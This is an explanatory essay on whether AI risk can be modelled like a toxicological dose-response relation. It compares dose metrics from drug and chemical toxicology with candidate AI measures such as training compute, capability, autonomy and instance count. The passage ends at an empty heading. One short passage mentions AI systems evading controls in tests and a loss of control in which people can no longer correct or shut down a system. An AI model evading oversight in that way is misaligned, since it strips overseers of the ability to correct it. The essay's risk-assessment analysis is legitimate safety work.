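# What Counts as the Dose When AI Risk Is Treated as a Dose-Response Relation

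## What a dose-response relation is and what it would mean for AI

A dose-response relation describes how the likelihood or severity of harm changes with the amount of something that acts on a target. The idea comes from toxicology. A toxicologist gives groups of animals different amounts of a chemical, counts the tumours or grades the liver damage in each group, and plots the harm against the amount. Regulators use these curves to set limits for pesticides, food additives and chemicals in workplace air.

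Some writers on AI policy have begun to borrow the idea, substituting "more AI" for more of a chemical. This is still a proposal, and there is no settled dose-response science of AI risk. One obstacle is that people who say risk rises with more AI variously mean more computation in training, more skill, more freedom to act, or more copies running. Toxicologists face the same difficulty with chemicals. They call the quantity on the horizontal axis the dose metric, but "exposure variable" suits both fields.

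LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Risk Assessment* defines a hazard as the capability of a substance to cause an adverse effect, and risk as the probability that it will do so under specific exposure conditions. Bleach in a locked cupboard is a serious hazard but a small risk. Exposure and dose link hazard to risk, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) distinguishes between them. Exposure is contact between an agent and the outer boundary of a body for some period, and dose is the amount of the agent that then crosses that boundary. The response is whatever harm the investigator has decided to count.

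### The four steps of the Red Book

American regulators took their working scheme from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, better known as the Red Book. It followed a decade of disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and it divided risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: does the chemical cause the health effect at all?
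2. Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of the effect change with the magnitude of exposure?
3. Exposure assessment: how much do people encounter, before or after regulation?
4. Risk characterization: how large is the resulting risk to people, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The committee distinguished all four from risk management, the weighing of costs, politics and values to decide whether to regulate. EPA still bases its practice on this scheme.

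The choice of exposure variable affects steps two and three. Step two yields harm per unit of dose and step three yields the number of units people receive, so an assessor can combine them directly only if both use the same unit. EPA says that if the toxicity tests measured dose as blood concentration, the exposure assessment has to provide blood concentrations too. Similarly, if researchers related AI harm to test scores while a regulator counted training operations, someone would have to convert one measure into the other.

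The Red Book left the unit of dose open. Its first chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, lists "What is the proper unit of dose?" among the judgements assessors have to make. It also asks whether lifetime risk depends only on the total dose, whether a person received it in early childhood or in old age. Agencies were then using at least four units to apply results from rats to people: milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, milligrams per square metre of body surface, parts per million in air, food or water, and milligrams per kilogram over a lifetime. The committee found no established scientific basis for preferring one of these, and reported that the choice of conversion could change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35. It also acknowledged that assessors usually do not know how much of a carcinogen reaches the affected organ, so they plot harm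 against the amount given. Eleven years later, the National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still described dose as an amount entering the body that "may be expressed in any of several ways".

### One swallowed chemical

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, illustrates those several ways. If an adult swallows 1,000 mg, that is the administered dose. Only part of it reaches the bloodstream. *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management*, a review, gives the share as 88%, and *Analgesic Effect of Acetaminophen*, another review, gives 60 to 88%, so about 600 to 880 mg reaches the blood.

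Now plot the concentration in the blood, C(t), against the time t since swallowing. The curve starts at zero, climbs steeply while the gut absorbs the drug, peaks after about an hour and then falls away in a long tail as the body clears roughly half of what remains every two and a half hours. Two numbers summarise the curve. The peak concentration, written Cmax, is its highest point, here 12.3 micrograms per millilitre. The area under the curve, or AUC, is concentration added up over time:

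AUC = ∫ C(t) dt, taken from t = 0 until the drug has gone.

For the gram taken by mouth, it is 44.4 microgram-hours per millilitre, the same total as a constant 10 micrograms per millilitre for about four and a half hours.

As long as everyone takes the drug the same way, the choice between these measures may hardly matter. *In vitro to in vivo acetaminophen hepatotoxicity extrapolation using classical schemes* describes mice that received injections of between 56 and 450 mg per kilogram; each dose had its own Cmax and its own AUC, so any of the three numbers would have put the doses in the same order. A change of route breaks the agreement. *Analgesic Effect of Acetaminophen* gives figures for the same gram taken by mouth and run into a vein:

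| | Swallowed | Into a vein |
|---|---|---|
| Amount given | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Time to peak | 1.0 h | 0.25 h |
| Cmax | 12.3 µg/ml | 21.6 µg/ml |
| AUC | 44.4 µg·h/ml | 50.0 µg·h/ml |

The two doses are equal in amount given. The intravenous dose is about 13% larger by AUC, a gap the review treats as no difference, and about 76% larger by Cmax.

A reactive by-product of the drug, NAPQI, injures the liver, and none of these numbers measures it. At ordinary doses the body turns 5 to 15% of the drug into NAPQI, which a protective molecule called glutathione neutralises at once. *Paracetamol Half-Life Declines over Time After an Acute Overdose* explains that in an overdose the harmless disposal routes saturate, a larger share of the drug becomes NAPQI, the glutathione runs out and liver damage follows. Doubling the number of tablets can therefore more than double the amount of NAPQI. The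 EPA uses the term "biologically effective dose" for the amount that reaches the organ where the harm occurs.

Quantities further along this chain tend to predict harm better. *A toxicokinetic model for thiamethoxam in rats*, a study of an insecticide, notes that toxic effects have long been known to correlate more closely with the dose available inside the body than with the dose administered. The best internal measure varies by chemical. In *Physiologically Based Toxicokinetic Modelling as a Tool to Support Risk Assessment*, for example, liver damage in rats given coumarin followed Cmax in the liver more closely than AUC.

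### Four candidates for the dose of AI

The AI candidates also run, very roughly, from the source towards the point of harm.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations is ten times the dose of one trained with 10²⁴. Like the milligrams on a packet of tablets, the figure is available before anyone uses the product.

Measured capability is what a system can do under stated test conditions. If testers set a hundred exercises in breaking into computers, a model that solves sixty counts as a higher dose than one that solves twenty, regardless of what each cost to train.

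Autonomy is how far a system acts without human approval or correction, and affordances are the tools, permissions, connections and computing budget it has in a given setting. If a model that answers questions in a chat window is given a company's email account, a payment card and permission to use both overnight, the dose by this measure rises considerably, even though the model's training compute has not changed.

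The number of instances is the number of copies running at once. If a program that ranks job applicants is slightly biased, one copy working for one employer can do limited damage, but ten thousand copies can spread the same bias across a labour market.

The parallel with paracetamol is imperfect in at least one respect. Physiology determines what happens between the tablet and the liver, without anyone deciding it case by case, whereas the path from a training run to a harm also depends on people's decisions. The developer chooses which tools to connect, and customers choose how many copies to run. An upstream measure of the AI dose can therefore diverge from the outcome in more ways, and how far it does so is an empirical question.

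Writers on AI risk already use the word "exposure" for something other than a dose. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), it means the people, property and systems located where an AI hazard could reach them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses it similarly in the notional equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, and gives the example of a chemical plant. The owner can reduce risk by switching to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or handing out protective clothing (vulnerability). Exposure in this sense covers who or what a hazard could reach, but not how much AI reaches them.

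### Why the response comes first

Toxicologists learned to start with the harm and then choose the exposure variable. The reverse order is tempting for AI because compute is easy to count and test scores are easy to compare. In *Risk Assessment*, a historical review of toxicology, Friess objected that standard cancer models gave no insight into which active substance, delivered to which tissue, an assessor should be modelling. In the same volume, Melvin Andersen asked, "A dose of what?", and set out steps for answering. The modeller starts with a toxic effect in a particular tissue, uses what is known of the mechanism to choose an appropriate measure of tissue dose, and only then builds a model to predict that measure from the amount given. On Andersen's account, nobody can define the tissue dose without some idea of how the harm happens.

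Many kinds of AI harm could count as the response. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI incidents, defines an AI harm as physical, psychological or otherwise consequential damage to individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. Three examples show how different the measures of dose on the horizontal axis could be.

If the response is a successful attack on, say, a hospital's computers, one very capable system in one attacker's hands may be enough, so the relevant dose would resemble a peak. If the response is psychological harm to a user, such as growing dependence on a chatbot companion, hours of conversation over several months seem a more natural measure. That is closer to an AUC, and training compute might be of little use to an investigator. If the response is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct a system or shut it down, the system's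 permissions and the number of copies seem at least as important as its skill. These are guesses about mechanism, and any of them could be wrong. But an investigator who settled on a single exposure variable beforehand could not discover that the three harms may need different ones.

The response also has to be something an investigator can count. The Red Book defines dose-response assessment in terms of the incidence of an effect in exposed populations, such as the proportion of rats that develop tumours. Investigators can count cases of psychological harm among a chatbot's users, and attacks if victims report them. But a society-wide loss of control has no incidence, because there is only one society to observe. The nearest substitute is how often systems evade controls in tests, and extrapolating from tests to the real world is at least as uncertain as extrapolating from rats to people.

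Current definitions of AI risk do not specify a dose. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual monitoring of AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified period. This is in effect the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its harm. Turning it into a dose-response relation would require adding an exposure variable and writing each probability as a function of it.

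### Who has brought the frame to AI

People have compared AI to industrial chemicals for some time. *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (April 2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, featured Rob Bilott, the lawyer who spent nearly three decades fighting manufacturers over PFAS, the persistent synthetic compounds known as forever chemicals. An article on Just Security likened AI to plastics, which have become nearly impossible to avoid. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has compared AI to asbestos, and the documentary maker Arthur Jones has compared it to the weedkiller Roundup.

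The fullest version is a 2026 essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*. It opens with DuPont, whose toxicologists noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and by the time public science caught up, the compounds were in food packaging, water supplies and human blood. The essay's central claim is that some AI harms will also build up at low doses, with more exposure making harm more likely or worse, while nobody can say which individuals AI has hurt. Its example is a hiring system that keeps ranking certain candidates a little lower, which almost nobody notices even though the damage is comparable to that of an easily seen automated rejection.

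The essay takes from the Red Book the advice to keep assessment separate from management, so that developers and governments must state openly how much risk they are accepting. It also warns that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. Its main illustration is a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its long-standing assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The essay points out that no new epidemiological data prompted the change. The choice of exposure variable is the same kind of default. The essay also includes the sceptical view of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought that ever finer risk quantification could become a permanent excuse for delay.

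The essay refers to "low dose" and "exposure" but gives no unit, so it doesn't specify whether a person's dose of AI is counted in hours, decisions or models. A unit is comparatively easy to choose for PFAS. In *Liver and Intestinal Fatty Acid Binding Proteins Are Not Critical for Perfluorooctanesulfonate*, a mouse study of one such compound, researchers gave measured oral doses, tracked the blood concentration and reported total exposure as the area under the concentration curve (AUC) over 65 days. There is little comparable work on AI, though at least one human trial has varied an AI system's behaviour in graded steps, as a dose.

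The essay gives two reasons why its analogy is imperfect. First, constraining systems that produce and summarise information raises questions of free expression that industrial chemicals do not. Second, the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, while AI models multiply and minor tweaks can change how safe a model is. The second reason is the bigger problem for choosing a dose. A milligram of a PFAS compound is the same substance in every laboratory, so results from different studies can be plotted on the same axis. If a small adjustment after training can make a model markedly more dangerous, two models with the same training compute may differ as much as equal weights of two different chemicals.

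## How toxicologists choose between measures of dose

The same weight of a chemical can do very different amounts of harm depending on how quickly the body receives it. *5-Fluorouracil Toxicity* (Mielke, Algharably and Gundert-Remy, 2025) describes a patient who should have received 4,612 mg of the cancer drug fluorouracil by infusion over 24 hours. The infusion ran too fast, and 3,052 mg went in within two hours. The patient lost a class of white blood cells that fights infection, and died of sepsis.

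The study reconstructed both schedules with a physiologically based model, which treats the body as connected compartments, such as the liver, fat and bone marrow, and calculates how the blood carries a drug between them.

| | Planned | Given by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4,612 mg | 3,052 mg |
| Duration | 24 h | 2 h |
| AUC | 99.5 mg·h/L | 82.5 mg·h/L |
| Peak | 4.2 mg/L | 27.7 mg/L |

By amount and by AUC, the accident was the smaller dose. By peak concentration it was more than six times the larger. (The paper's discussion puts the planned peak at 4.6 mg/L, but 99.5 divided by 24 hours is about 4.1, which favours the lower figure.)

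One death can't show which measure matters, especially because nobody knows how this patient would have fared on the planned schedule. So the authors ran their model on published records of 138 other patients, including some overdose cases. Of the 138, 86 had life-threatening toxicity. All but one of the patients whose modelled concentration stayed below 6 mg/L escaped it, even when their AUC reached 130, over three times the recommended maximum of 40. Above 6 mg/L, patients had life-threatening reactions even when their AUC was only slightly over 40. The authors then gave both measures to an algorithm limited to a single split of the patients, and it split them by concentration, at 6 mg/L. The estimated probability of life-threatening toxicity was 0.03 below that cut-off and 0.86 above it.

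Mielke and colleagues also collected 321 AUC values from three studies of milder side effects. Few patients had symptoms below 3 mg/L, and the proportion rose steeply between 3 and 4 mg/L. These data can't show whether AUC or concentration is the better measure, because every patient had the same 24-hour schedule and the researchers calculated concentration by dividing AUC by the infusion time, so the two measures rise and fall together. Only the data from the 138 patients, whose schedules varied, can be used to distinguish them.

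Oncologists had settled on AUC largely because they chose their target range by how well the drug worked against tumours and gave less weight to toxicity. The target also protects patients reasonably well under normal conditions, since an AUC of 40 over a 24-hour infusion implies an average concentration of 1.7 mg/L, far below dangerous levels. Compressing the schedule removes this protection. The paper warns that the length of an infusion matters as well as the concentration, because a moderate concentration can also add up to a large total exposure.

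### A safety verdict that turned on the measure

Coumarin is a fragrance ingredient that people also consume in food. It damaged the liver in oral studies, which regulators used to set a tolerable daily intake of 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment then estimated that, in the worst case, cosmetics alone could expose a consumer to 0.14 mg per kilogram a day through the skin. This exceeded the tolerable intake under the standard method, which corrects for how much of a chemical the skin absorbs and then compares amounts.

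In *Physiologically Based Toxicokinetic Modelling as a Tool to Support Risk Assessment*, Mielke and Gundert-Remy modelled a person who takes in the tolerable amount, 0.1 mg per kilogram, in three ways. For skin, the absorption half-life (the time the body takes to absorb half the dose) depends on the product.

| Route | Absorption half-life | Peak in liver (µg/kg) | AUC in liver (µg·h/kg) | AUC in blood (µg·h/kg) |
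|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed | 20 min | 3.6 | 1.8 | 32 |
| Skin, fast | 30 min | 1.2 | 1.8 | 77 |
| Skin, slow | 960 min | 0.06 | 1.8 | 77 |

The amount absorbed and the liver AUC are the same in every row, but the liver's peak concentration varies sixty-fold and is lower after skin exposure. Blood AUC is more than twice as high after skin exposure, because the liver breaks down much of the swallowed coumarin before it reaches the general circulation. An assessor could therefore rank the skin route as safer, equally dangerous or more dangerous by choosing a different column.

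To choose between peak concentration and the area under the concentration-time curve (AUC), the researchers used 11 oral studies in rats, with doses between 2.3 and 535 mg per kilogram a day and durations between 4 and 104 weeks. They graded the 31 liver responses from 0 (no effect) to 4 (massive damage) and used a rat version of the model to estimate the liver's peak concentration and AUC for each. Severity rose systematically with the peak but not with AUC. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared plotted points by eye and the concentrations were simulated. But the AUC values spanned a thousandfold range, so a strong relationship between AUC and severity would probably have shown up.

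If risk depends on the peak level in the liver, cosmetics look acceptable. Even at twice the tolerable intake, the modelled peak after skin exposure stayed below the peak from swallowing the tolerable amount. The institute's exposure estimate had not changed, but the authors reached a different verdict because they used a different measure of dose.

The same paper includes a case in which the authors couldn't identify the right measure. For bisphenol A, a plastics chemical that also coats till receipts, they had no data to show whether liver toxicity follows peak or AUC, so they calculated both. Swallowing the tolerable intake of the time produced a liver AUC 96 times as high as the estimated exposure from handling receipts, and a peak about 700 times as high. Receipts looked safe on either measure, and the choice could wait. (European regulators have since cut the tolerable intake drastically,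 so that reassurance is out of date even though the method is sound.)

### Damage that adds up and damage that needs a peak

Aristolochic acid, a plant toxin in some traditional medicines, seems to work differently. In an incident that came to light in 1993, contaminated slimming pills exposed more than 1,800 Belgian women to it, and over 100 developed chronic kidney failure. The body converts the toxin into a reactive molecule that binds to DNA in the kidney, forming what researchers call DNA adducts. Kidney cells repair the main type poorly, and patients still had raised adduct levels 89 months after they stopped taking the pills.

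Damage of this kind should follow AUC. Suppose that cells form adducts at a rate proportional to the concentration, aC(t), and never remove them. The number of adducts A is then the sum over time:

A = ∫ aC(t) dt = a × AUC.

A brief high concentration and a long low one leave the same number of adducts if their AUCs are equal. Abdullah, Wesseling and colleagues (2020), in *Defining in vivo dose‐response curves for kidney DNA adduct formation*, made this assumption explicitly. They exposed pig kidney cells to the toxin for 24 hours at concentrations up to 20 micromolar and found that adducts rose linearly with concentration. Because every exposure lasted the same time, doubling the concentration doubled both the peak and the AUC, so the results are consistent with using AUC but don't test that choice. The case for AUC here rests on the chemistry and the poor repair.

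Whether chloroform causes some harms depends on the dosing schedule. Researchers have given it to rodents by gavage, all at once through a tube into the stomach, and in drinking water, which the animals sip through the day. Borgert, Fuentes and Burgoon (2021), in *Principles of dose-setting in toxicology studies*, report that high gavage doses produce peak concentrations high enough to kill liver and kidney cells, while even larger daily amounts in water do not. Tumours arise in those organs only when the peaks are high enough to kill cells. Ranking the doses by milligrams per day would therefore put them in the wrong order for these harms.

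Borgert and colleagues argue that regulators should stop testing at doses that overwhelm an animal's ability to clear a chemical, and chloroform is a convenient example for them. But the German commission that sets workplace limits takes a similar view of the mechanism. Writing for the commission, Hartwig (2025) explains in *Chloroform* that liver and kidney tumours appeared only alongside tissue damage, and that the decisive step is the regrowth of tissue to replace dead cells. Enzymes turn chloroform into phosgene, which glutathione can neutralise until supplies run low, much as it neutralises the toxic by-product of paracetamol. Chloroform absorbed slowly would plausibly leave enough glutathione to neutralise the phosgene.

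### Haber's rule and its exponent

Peak and AUC are two points on a continuum. The German chemist Fritz Haber, who studied poison gases, observed that the concentration of a gas multiplied by the time an animal took to die was roughly constant:

C × t = k.

Here C is the concentration, t is the duration and k is a constant for a given gas and a given effect. If Haber's rule holds, halving the concentration doubles the time needed to cause the same harm, and AUC is the right measure of dose. Haber himself acknowledged that the rule doesn't always hold. A more general version adds an exponent:

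Cⁿ × t = k.

Exposures of 1 unit for 10 hours and 10 units for 1 hour have the same total, but the value of n determines how they compare.

| n | Cⁿ × t for 1 unit over 10 h | Cⁿ × t for 10 units over 1 h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 |

At n = 1 the exposures are equal doses. At n = 2 the short, intense one is ten times the dose of the other, and someone who could tolerate just under 10 hours at 1 unit could tolerate just under 6 minutes at 10 units. At n = 3 they could tolerate just under 36 seconds.

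If the concentration varies over time, the corresponding quantity is ∫ C(t)ⁿ dt, which is the AUC when n = 1. Taking the nth root gives something like a concentration, which approaches the peak as n grows. For the first exposure above, the root falls from 10 at n = 1 to about 2.2 at n = 3 and about 1.3 at n = 10, approaching the peak concentration of 1. For the second, the root is 10 at every n, the same as the peak concentration. A harm that depends only on Cmax is the limiting case of a very large n.

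The fluorouracil accident is a rough example. If we treat each infusion as a constant concentration at its peak level, lasting just long enough to give the right AUC, the accidental dose is 0.83 times the planned dose at n = 1, about 5.5 times at n = 2, and about 36 times at n = 3. This somewhat exaggerates the accident, since the real concentration rose and fell. The accidental dose becomes the larger one once n passes about 1.1, so a fairly small departure from Haber's rule can reverse the ranking.

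To estimate n, an experimenter has to vary concentration and time separately. Macko, Palosaari and Whelan (2021), in *Extrapolating from acute to chronic toxicity in vitro*, exposed human liver cells to five chemicals at eight concentrations each and photographed them for up to 86 hours, counting the dead. For the cancer drug tamoxifen and a biocide, the concentration that killed half the cells barely changed between 30 and 86 hours. Extra time made little difference, which corresponds to a very large n. For cadmium chloride, the mould toxin aflatoxin B1 and the pesticide rotenone, the lethal concentration kept falling as the hours passed. (Macko and colleagues put the exponent on time, so their values are the reciprocal of n as used here.)

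The difference matters a great deal when extrapolating from short tests. Under Haber's rule, going from a 90-day animal study to a two-year one means dividing the harmful concentration by 8, close to the factor of 10 that regulators often use by default. But when Macko and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 300 days, roughly the lifespan of a liver cell, the lethal concentrations of rotenone and tamoxifen differed by seven orders of magnitude. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, since 300 days is more than 80 times as long as the period the data cover, but it shows how badly one rule for all chemicals could go wrong.

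Some toxicants depart from the rule in the opposite direction. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, a review of a class of insecticides, describes experiments in which Druckrey and colleagues gave animals carcinogens such as diethylnitrosamine. The effect grew with C × t², and sometimes with a higher power of time. This is equivalent to n of 0.5 or less, so 1 unit for 10 hours does more harm than 10 units for 1 hour. AUC understates the danger of slow exposure here, and the peak understates it even more. AUC could therefore be the right measure for DNA adducts but not for the cancers that follow years later.

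A further refinement adds a threshold concentration, C₀. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* uses the form (C − C₀)ⁿ × t = k, in which concentrations up to C₀ contribute nothing, however long they last. If C₀ were 2 units, the 10-hour exposure in the table would count as zero. Chloroform in drinking water may work this way.

### Three criteria for a measure

The most basic criterion, and the one Melvin Andersen began with, is that the measure of dose should fit the mechanism of harm, including how the damage depends on time. Toxicologists have reason to use the total over time when a chemical leaves lasting adducts, and the peak level when it does harm by exhausting a defence. Mechanism rules out some measures, but a convincing argument from mechanism can still be wrong, which is why the rat data on coumarin were worth collecting.

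Toxicologists also need a measure they can obtain, preferably in time to act on it. During an infusion, staff can routinely sample a patient's blood but not their bone marrow. Mielke and colleagues propose a blood test one hour after the infusion starts, when the drug's concentration should be about half its eventual plateau. A reading above 3 mg/L predicts a plateau above 6 mg/L, so staff can slow the pump. One existing test takes about 11 minutes. AUC is less helpful here because the full curve is known only after the patient has received the drug. Blood is easy to sample but can be misleading, as it would have been for anyone assessing coumarin's risk to the liver.

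The third criterion, screening off, is the most demanding. A measure M screens off the route and schedule if, once M is known, they add nothing to a prediction of harm:

P(harm | M, route, schedule) = P(harm | M).

To test a measure of dose, an investigator finds or creates cases where the measure has the same value but the route or schedule differs, and checks whether the harm differs too. If it does, the measure omits something that affects harm. Daily amount fails this test for chloroform, because a smaller amount given by gavage harms animals while a larger amount given in water does not. The area under the concentration-time curve (AUC) does poorly for fluorouracil, because patients with similar AUCs had very different outcomes depending on the drug's concentration.

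The evidence doesn't settle whether fluorouracil's concentration screens off the other measures of dose. That is a stronger property than being the best available measure, though the two are easily confused. The sorting algorithm was limited to one question, so it could pick the better single predictor but couldn't show whether AUC would still have helped once concentration was known. An earlier analysis of the same 138 patients combined two cut-offs, a rate of 150 mg per hour and a total of 2,000 mg, which hints that both rate and total matter.

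The test also needs data in which the candidate measures vary separately, but they are often correlated. Workers who experience high peaks of a chemical tend to have high cumulative exposure as well. *Peak Exposures in Epidemiologic Studies and Cancer Risks* therefore recommends comparing the associations for peak exposure, cumulative exposure and duration before treating any of them as causal. It also says that if the evidence that a chemical causes cancer comes from workers' peak exposures, regulators should avoid the inconsistency of basing the dose-response curve on cumulative exposure, as standard risk figures do.

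When the data don't show which measure of dose to use, assessors can report results for more than one. The European Food Safety Authority's pesticides panel recommends this in its *Scientific Opinion on the application of physiologically based kinetic (PBK) modelling*, which concerns the use of cell experiments to predict harm to the developing brain. The panel advises matching exposures in cells to exposures in people by peak or steady-state concentration, repeating the calculation with other measures such as AUC, and treating any difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

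Screening off also applies to doses that are not chemicals. If measured capability were the right exposure variable for some AI harm, then among equally capable systems, knowing each system's training compute or tools should not improve a prediction of that harm. As with workers and solvents, the comparison is informative only if the candidate measures sometimes diverge.

### When equal internal doses do unequal harm

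Measuring the dose in the tissue rather than outside the body is usually an improvement, but equal tissue doses can still do unequal harm. Regulators allow for this by default when they extrapolate from animals to people. They often divide the safe animal dose by 10, which comes from multiplying a factor of 4 for differences in how bodies absorb and clear a chemical by a factor of 2.5 for differences in how sensitive the tissues are. Matching the internal dose perfectly would remove the need for the factor of 4 but not the factor of 2.5.

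The aristolochic acid study shows how large the discrepancies can be. Abdullah and colleagues assumed that a given AUC would produce as many adducts in the kidneys of rats, mice and humans as in their pig cells. The prediction for rats fell within the published measurements, but these ranged over three orders of magnitude, so the match is weak evidence. In mice, published adduct levels were between 4.5 and 1,800 times as high as predicted. The researchers suspect that mouse cells convert more of the toxin into its reactive form. Part of the gap may also arise because one of the three mouse studies used injections, whereas the predictions were for swallowed toxin.

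The effects of chloroform can differ even within a species. The same treatment damages the kidneys of male mice more than those of females, because male kidneys contain more of the enzymes that turn chloroform into phosgene. Rats, rabbits and guinea pigs show no such sex difference. So even if toxicologists knew how much chloroform was in a mouse's kidneys, the mouse's sex would still help them predict the damage. If they could measure phosgene, which is very short-lived, they might no longer need to know the sex.

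Extrapolating from cell culture to living animals causes similar trouble. Dichamp, Cellière and colleagues (2023), in *In vitro to in vivo acetaminophen hepatotoxicity extrapolation*, applied paracetamol to liver cells from one strain of mouse and injected it into live mice of the same strain. They matched exposures first by AUC and then by Cmax, but neither measure gave the same fraction of dead liver cells in the dish and the mouse. Several differences probably explain this. The concentration in a dish stays nearly constant for 24 hours, whereas a mouse clears the drug within hours. The live liver also had more active enzymes and started with about half as much protective glutathione.

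A defender of internal dose can fairly object that the experiment matched paracetamol instead of its toxic by-product, NAPQI. When Dichamp and colleagues modelled how cells make and neutralise NAPQI, some versions of the model predicted the damage in live mice, but others that fitted the cell data equally well predicted it incorrectly. Measuring dose further down the causal chain is better in principle, but each added step introduces more quantities to estimate.

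Some critics also object that AUC treats an hour in a mouse as equivalent to an hour in a person, although a mouse lives for two or three years and its bodily processes run much faster. If tissues respond to biological time rather than clock time, equal AUCs are not equal doses across species, even when concentrations are measured perfectly.

### Why regulators still write limits in external units

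Rules for factories mostly specify concentrations in air rather than in blood or tissue, usually in one or more of three forms. An 8-hour limit caps the average concentration over a shift, calculated as (C₁t₁ + C₂t₂ + …)/8, where each C is a concentration and each t is the number of hours spent at it. A short-term limit caps the average over a brief period, typically 15 minutes. A ceiling is a level that the concentration must never exceed.

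Workplace exposure limits use concentrations in air as stand-ins for the internal measures of dose. The limit on the 8-hour average controls total exposure, as AUC does, and assumes Haber's rule with n = 1. The short-term limit and the ceiling control the peak. For chloroform, the German limit is 0.5 millilitres per cubic metre of air averaged over the shift, with short excursions of up to twice that. Suppose a worker spends 15 minutes in air containing 16 ml/m³ and the rest of the shift in clean air. The average is 16 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.5 ml/m³, which meets the shift limit, but the peak is 16 times the short-term limit. If a chemical does its harm through peaks, a limit on the average alone would allow dangerous exposures like this.

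Toxicologists use external units mainly for practical reasons. An employer can control the air by fixing a leak or installing a fan, and a small pump on a worker's collar can sample it all day. Blood tests need a needle and the worker's consent, and two people at the same bench will have different readings. A blood sample at the end of a shift would also reveal little about chloroform exposure that morning, because in four volunteers the later phase of chloroform's decline in the blood had a half-life of about an hour and a half. Germany sets limits on blood or urine measurements for some workplace chemicals, but not for chloroform.

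Toxicologists use the internal dose earlier, when they set the external limit. The chloroform limit is based on a 13-week study of rats and mice in which higher concentrations increased cell growth in the liver and kidney, but 5 ml/m³ did not. People at work breathe more air than resting animals do, which raises their internal dose, but chloroform dissolves nearly three times as readily in rodent blood as in human blood, so rodents absorb more from the same air. Hartwig reports that the commission reconsidered its limit to account for workers' heavier breathing and kept it at 0.5 ml/m³.

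An air limit is only as reliable as that conversion, which assumes that the chemical enters through the lungs. Chloroform also passes through skin, so the commission marks it with an H, for the German *Haut* ("skin"), to warn that a worker who handles the liquid can absorb a significant dose even when the air meets every limit.

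## Training compute as the dose

Training compute is the closest thing AI has to an administered dose. A developer chooses the amount in advance and can count it afterwards, but it affects people only through many intermediate steps. Toxicologists accept an external measure like this when they know how to convert it into a measure closer to the harm, but for compute that conversion keeps changing.

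### How to count it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model receives text broken into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It predicts the next token over and over, while the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

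training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The 8-billion-parameter version learned from the same number of tokens and comes to 7.5 × 10²³, about a fiftieth as much.

The formula covers pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then add post-training, which turns the text predictor into a usable assistant and can teach it particular skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose compute estimates other researchers often use, adds the operations from both stages with equal weight. It leaves out the computing used to generate artificial training text. Experiments before the final training run don't normally count either. Most commercial developers publish neither parameter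 counts nor token counts, so outside estimates for their models are much rougher than the calculation above.

### What scaling laws establish

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text with a number called the loss. For a fixed training recipe, loss falls smoothly as compute C rises, following what AI researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ.

More compute cannot reduce the loss below L₀, because what people write next is partly unpredictable. The constants a and b depend on the recipe. If b were 0.15, for instance, ten times the compute would shrink the part of the loss above L₀ by about 29%. A developer can fit the curve to small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one.

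Each training recipe has its own curve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap widens with scale because the two designs have different scaling exponents.

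Even with the same design, developers can divide a given amount of compute differently between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models and the rest on more text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the older advice wasted less than a factor of ten in compute across much of the range developers use, which is still a large error in a measure of dose.

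A low loss doesn't reveal which tasks a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three generations of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

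Here b stands for the quality of the recipe and k for how much the score rises with compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. That is a bit more than a third of the gap between GPT-4, which scored 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, which scored 2.65. Each family had only four models, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

Nobody has a comparable law relating capability to harm, which also depends on who uses the model, what it can access and how well its targets defend themselves. Scaling laws are therefore strong evidence about a model's loss, but weaker evidence about its capabilities and very little evidence about the harm it will cause.

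### Equal compute, unequal models

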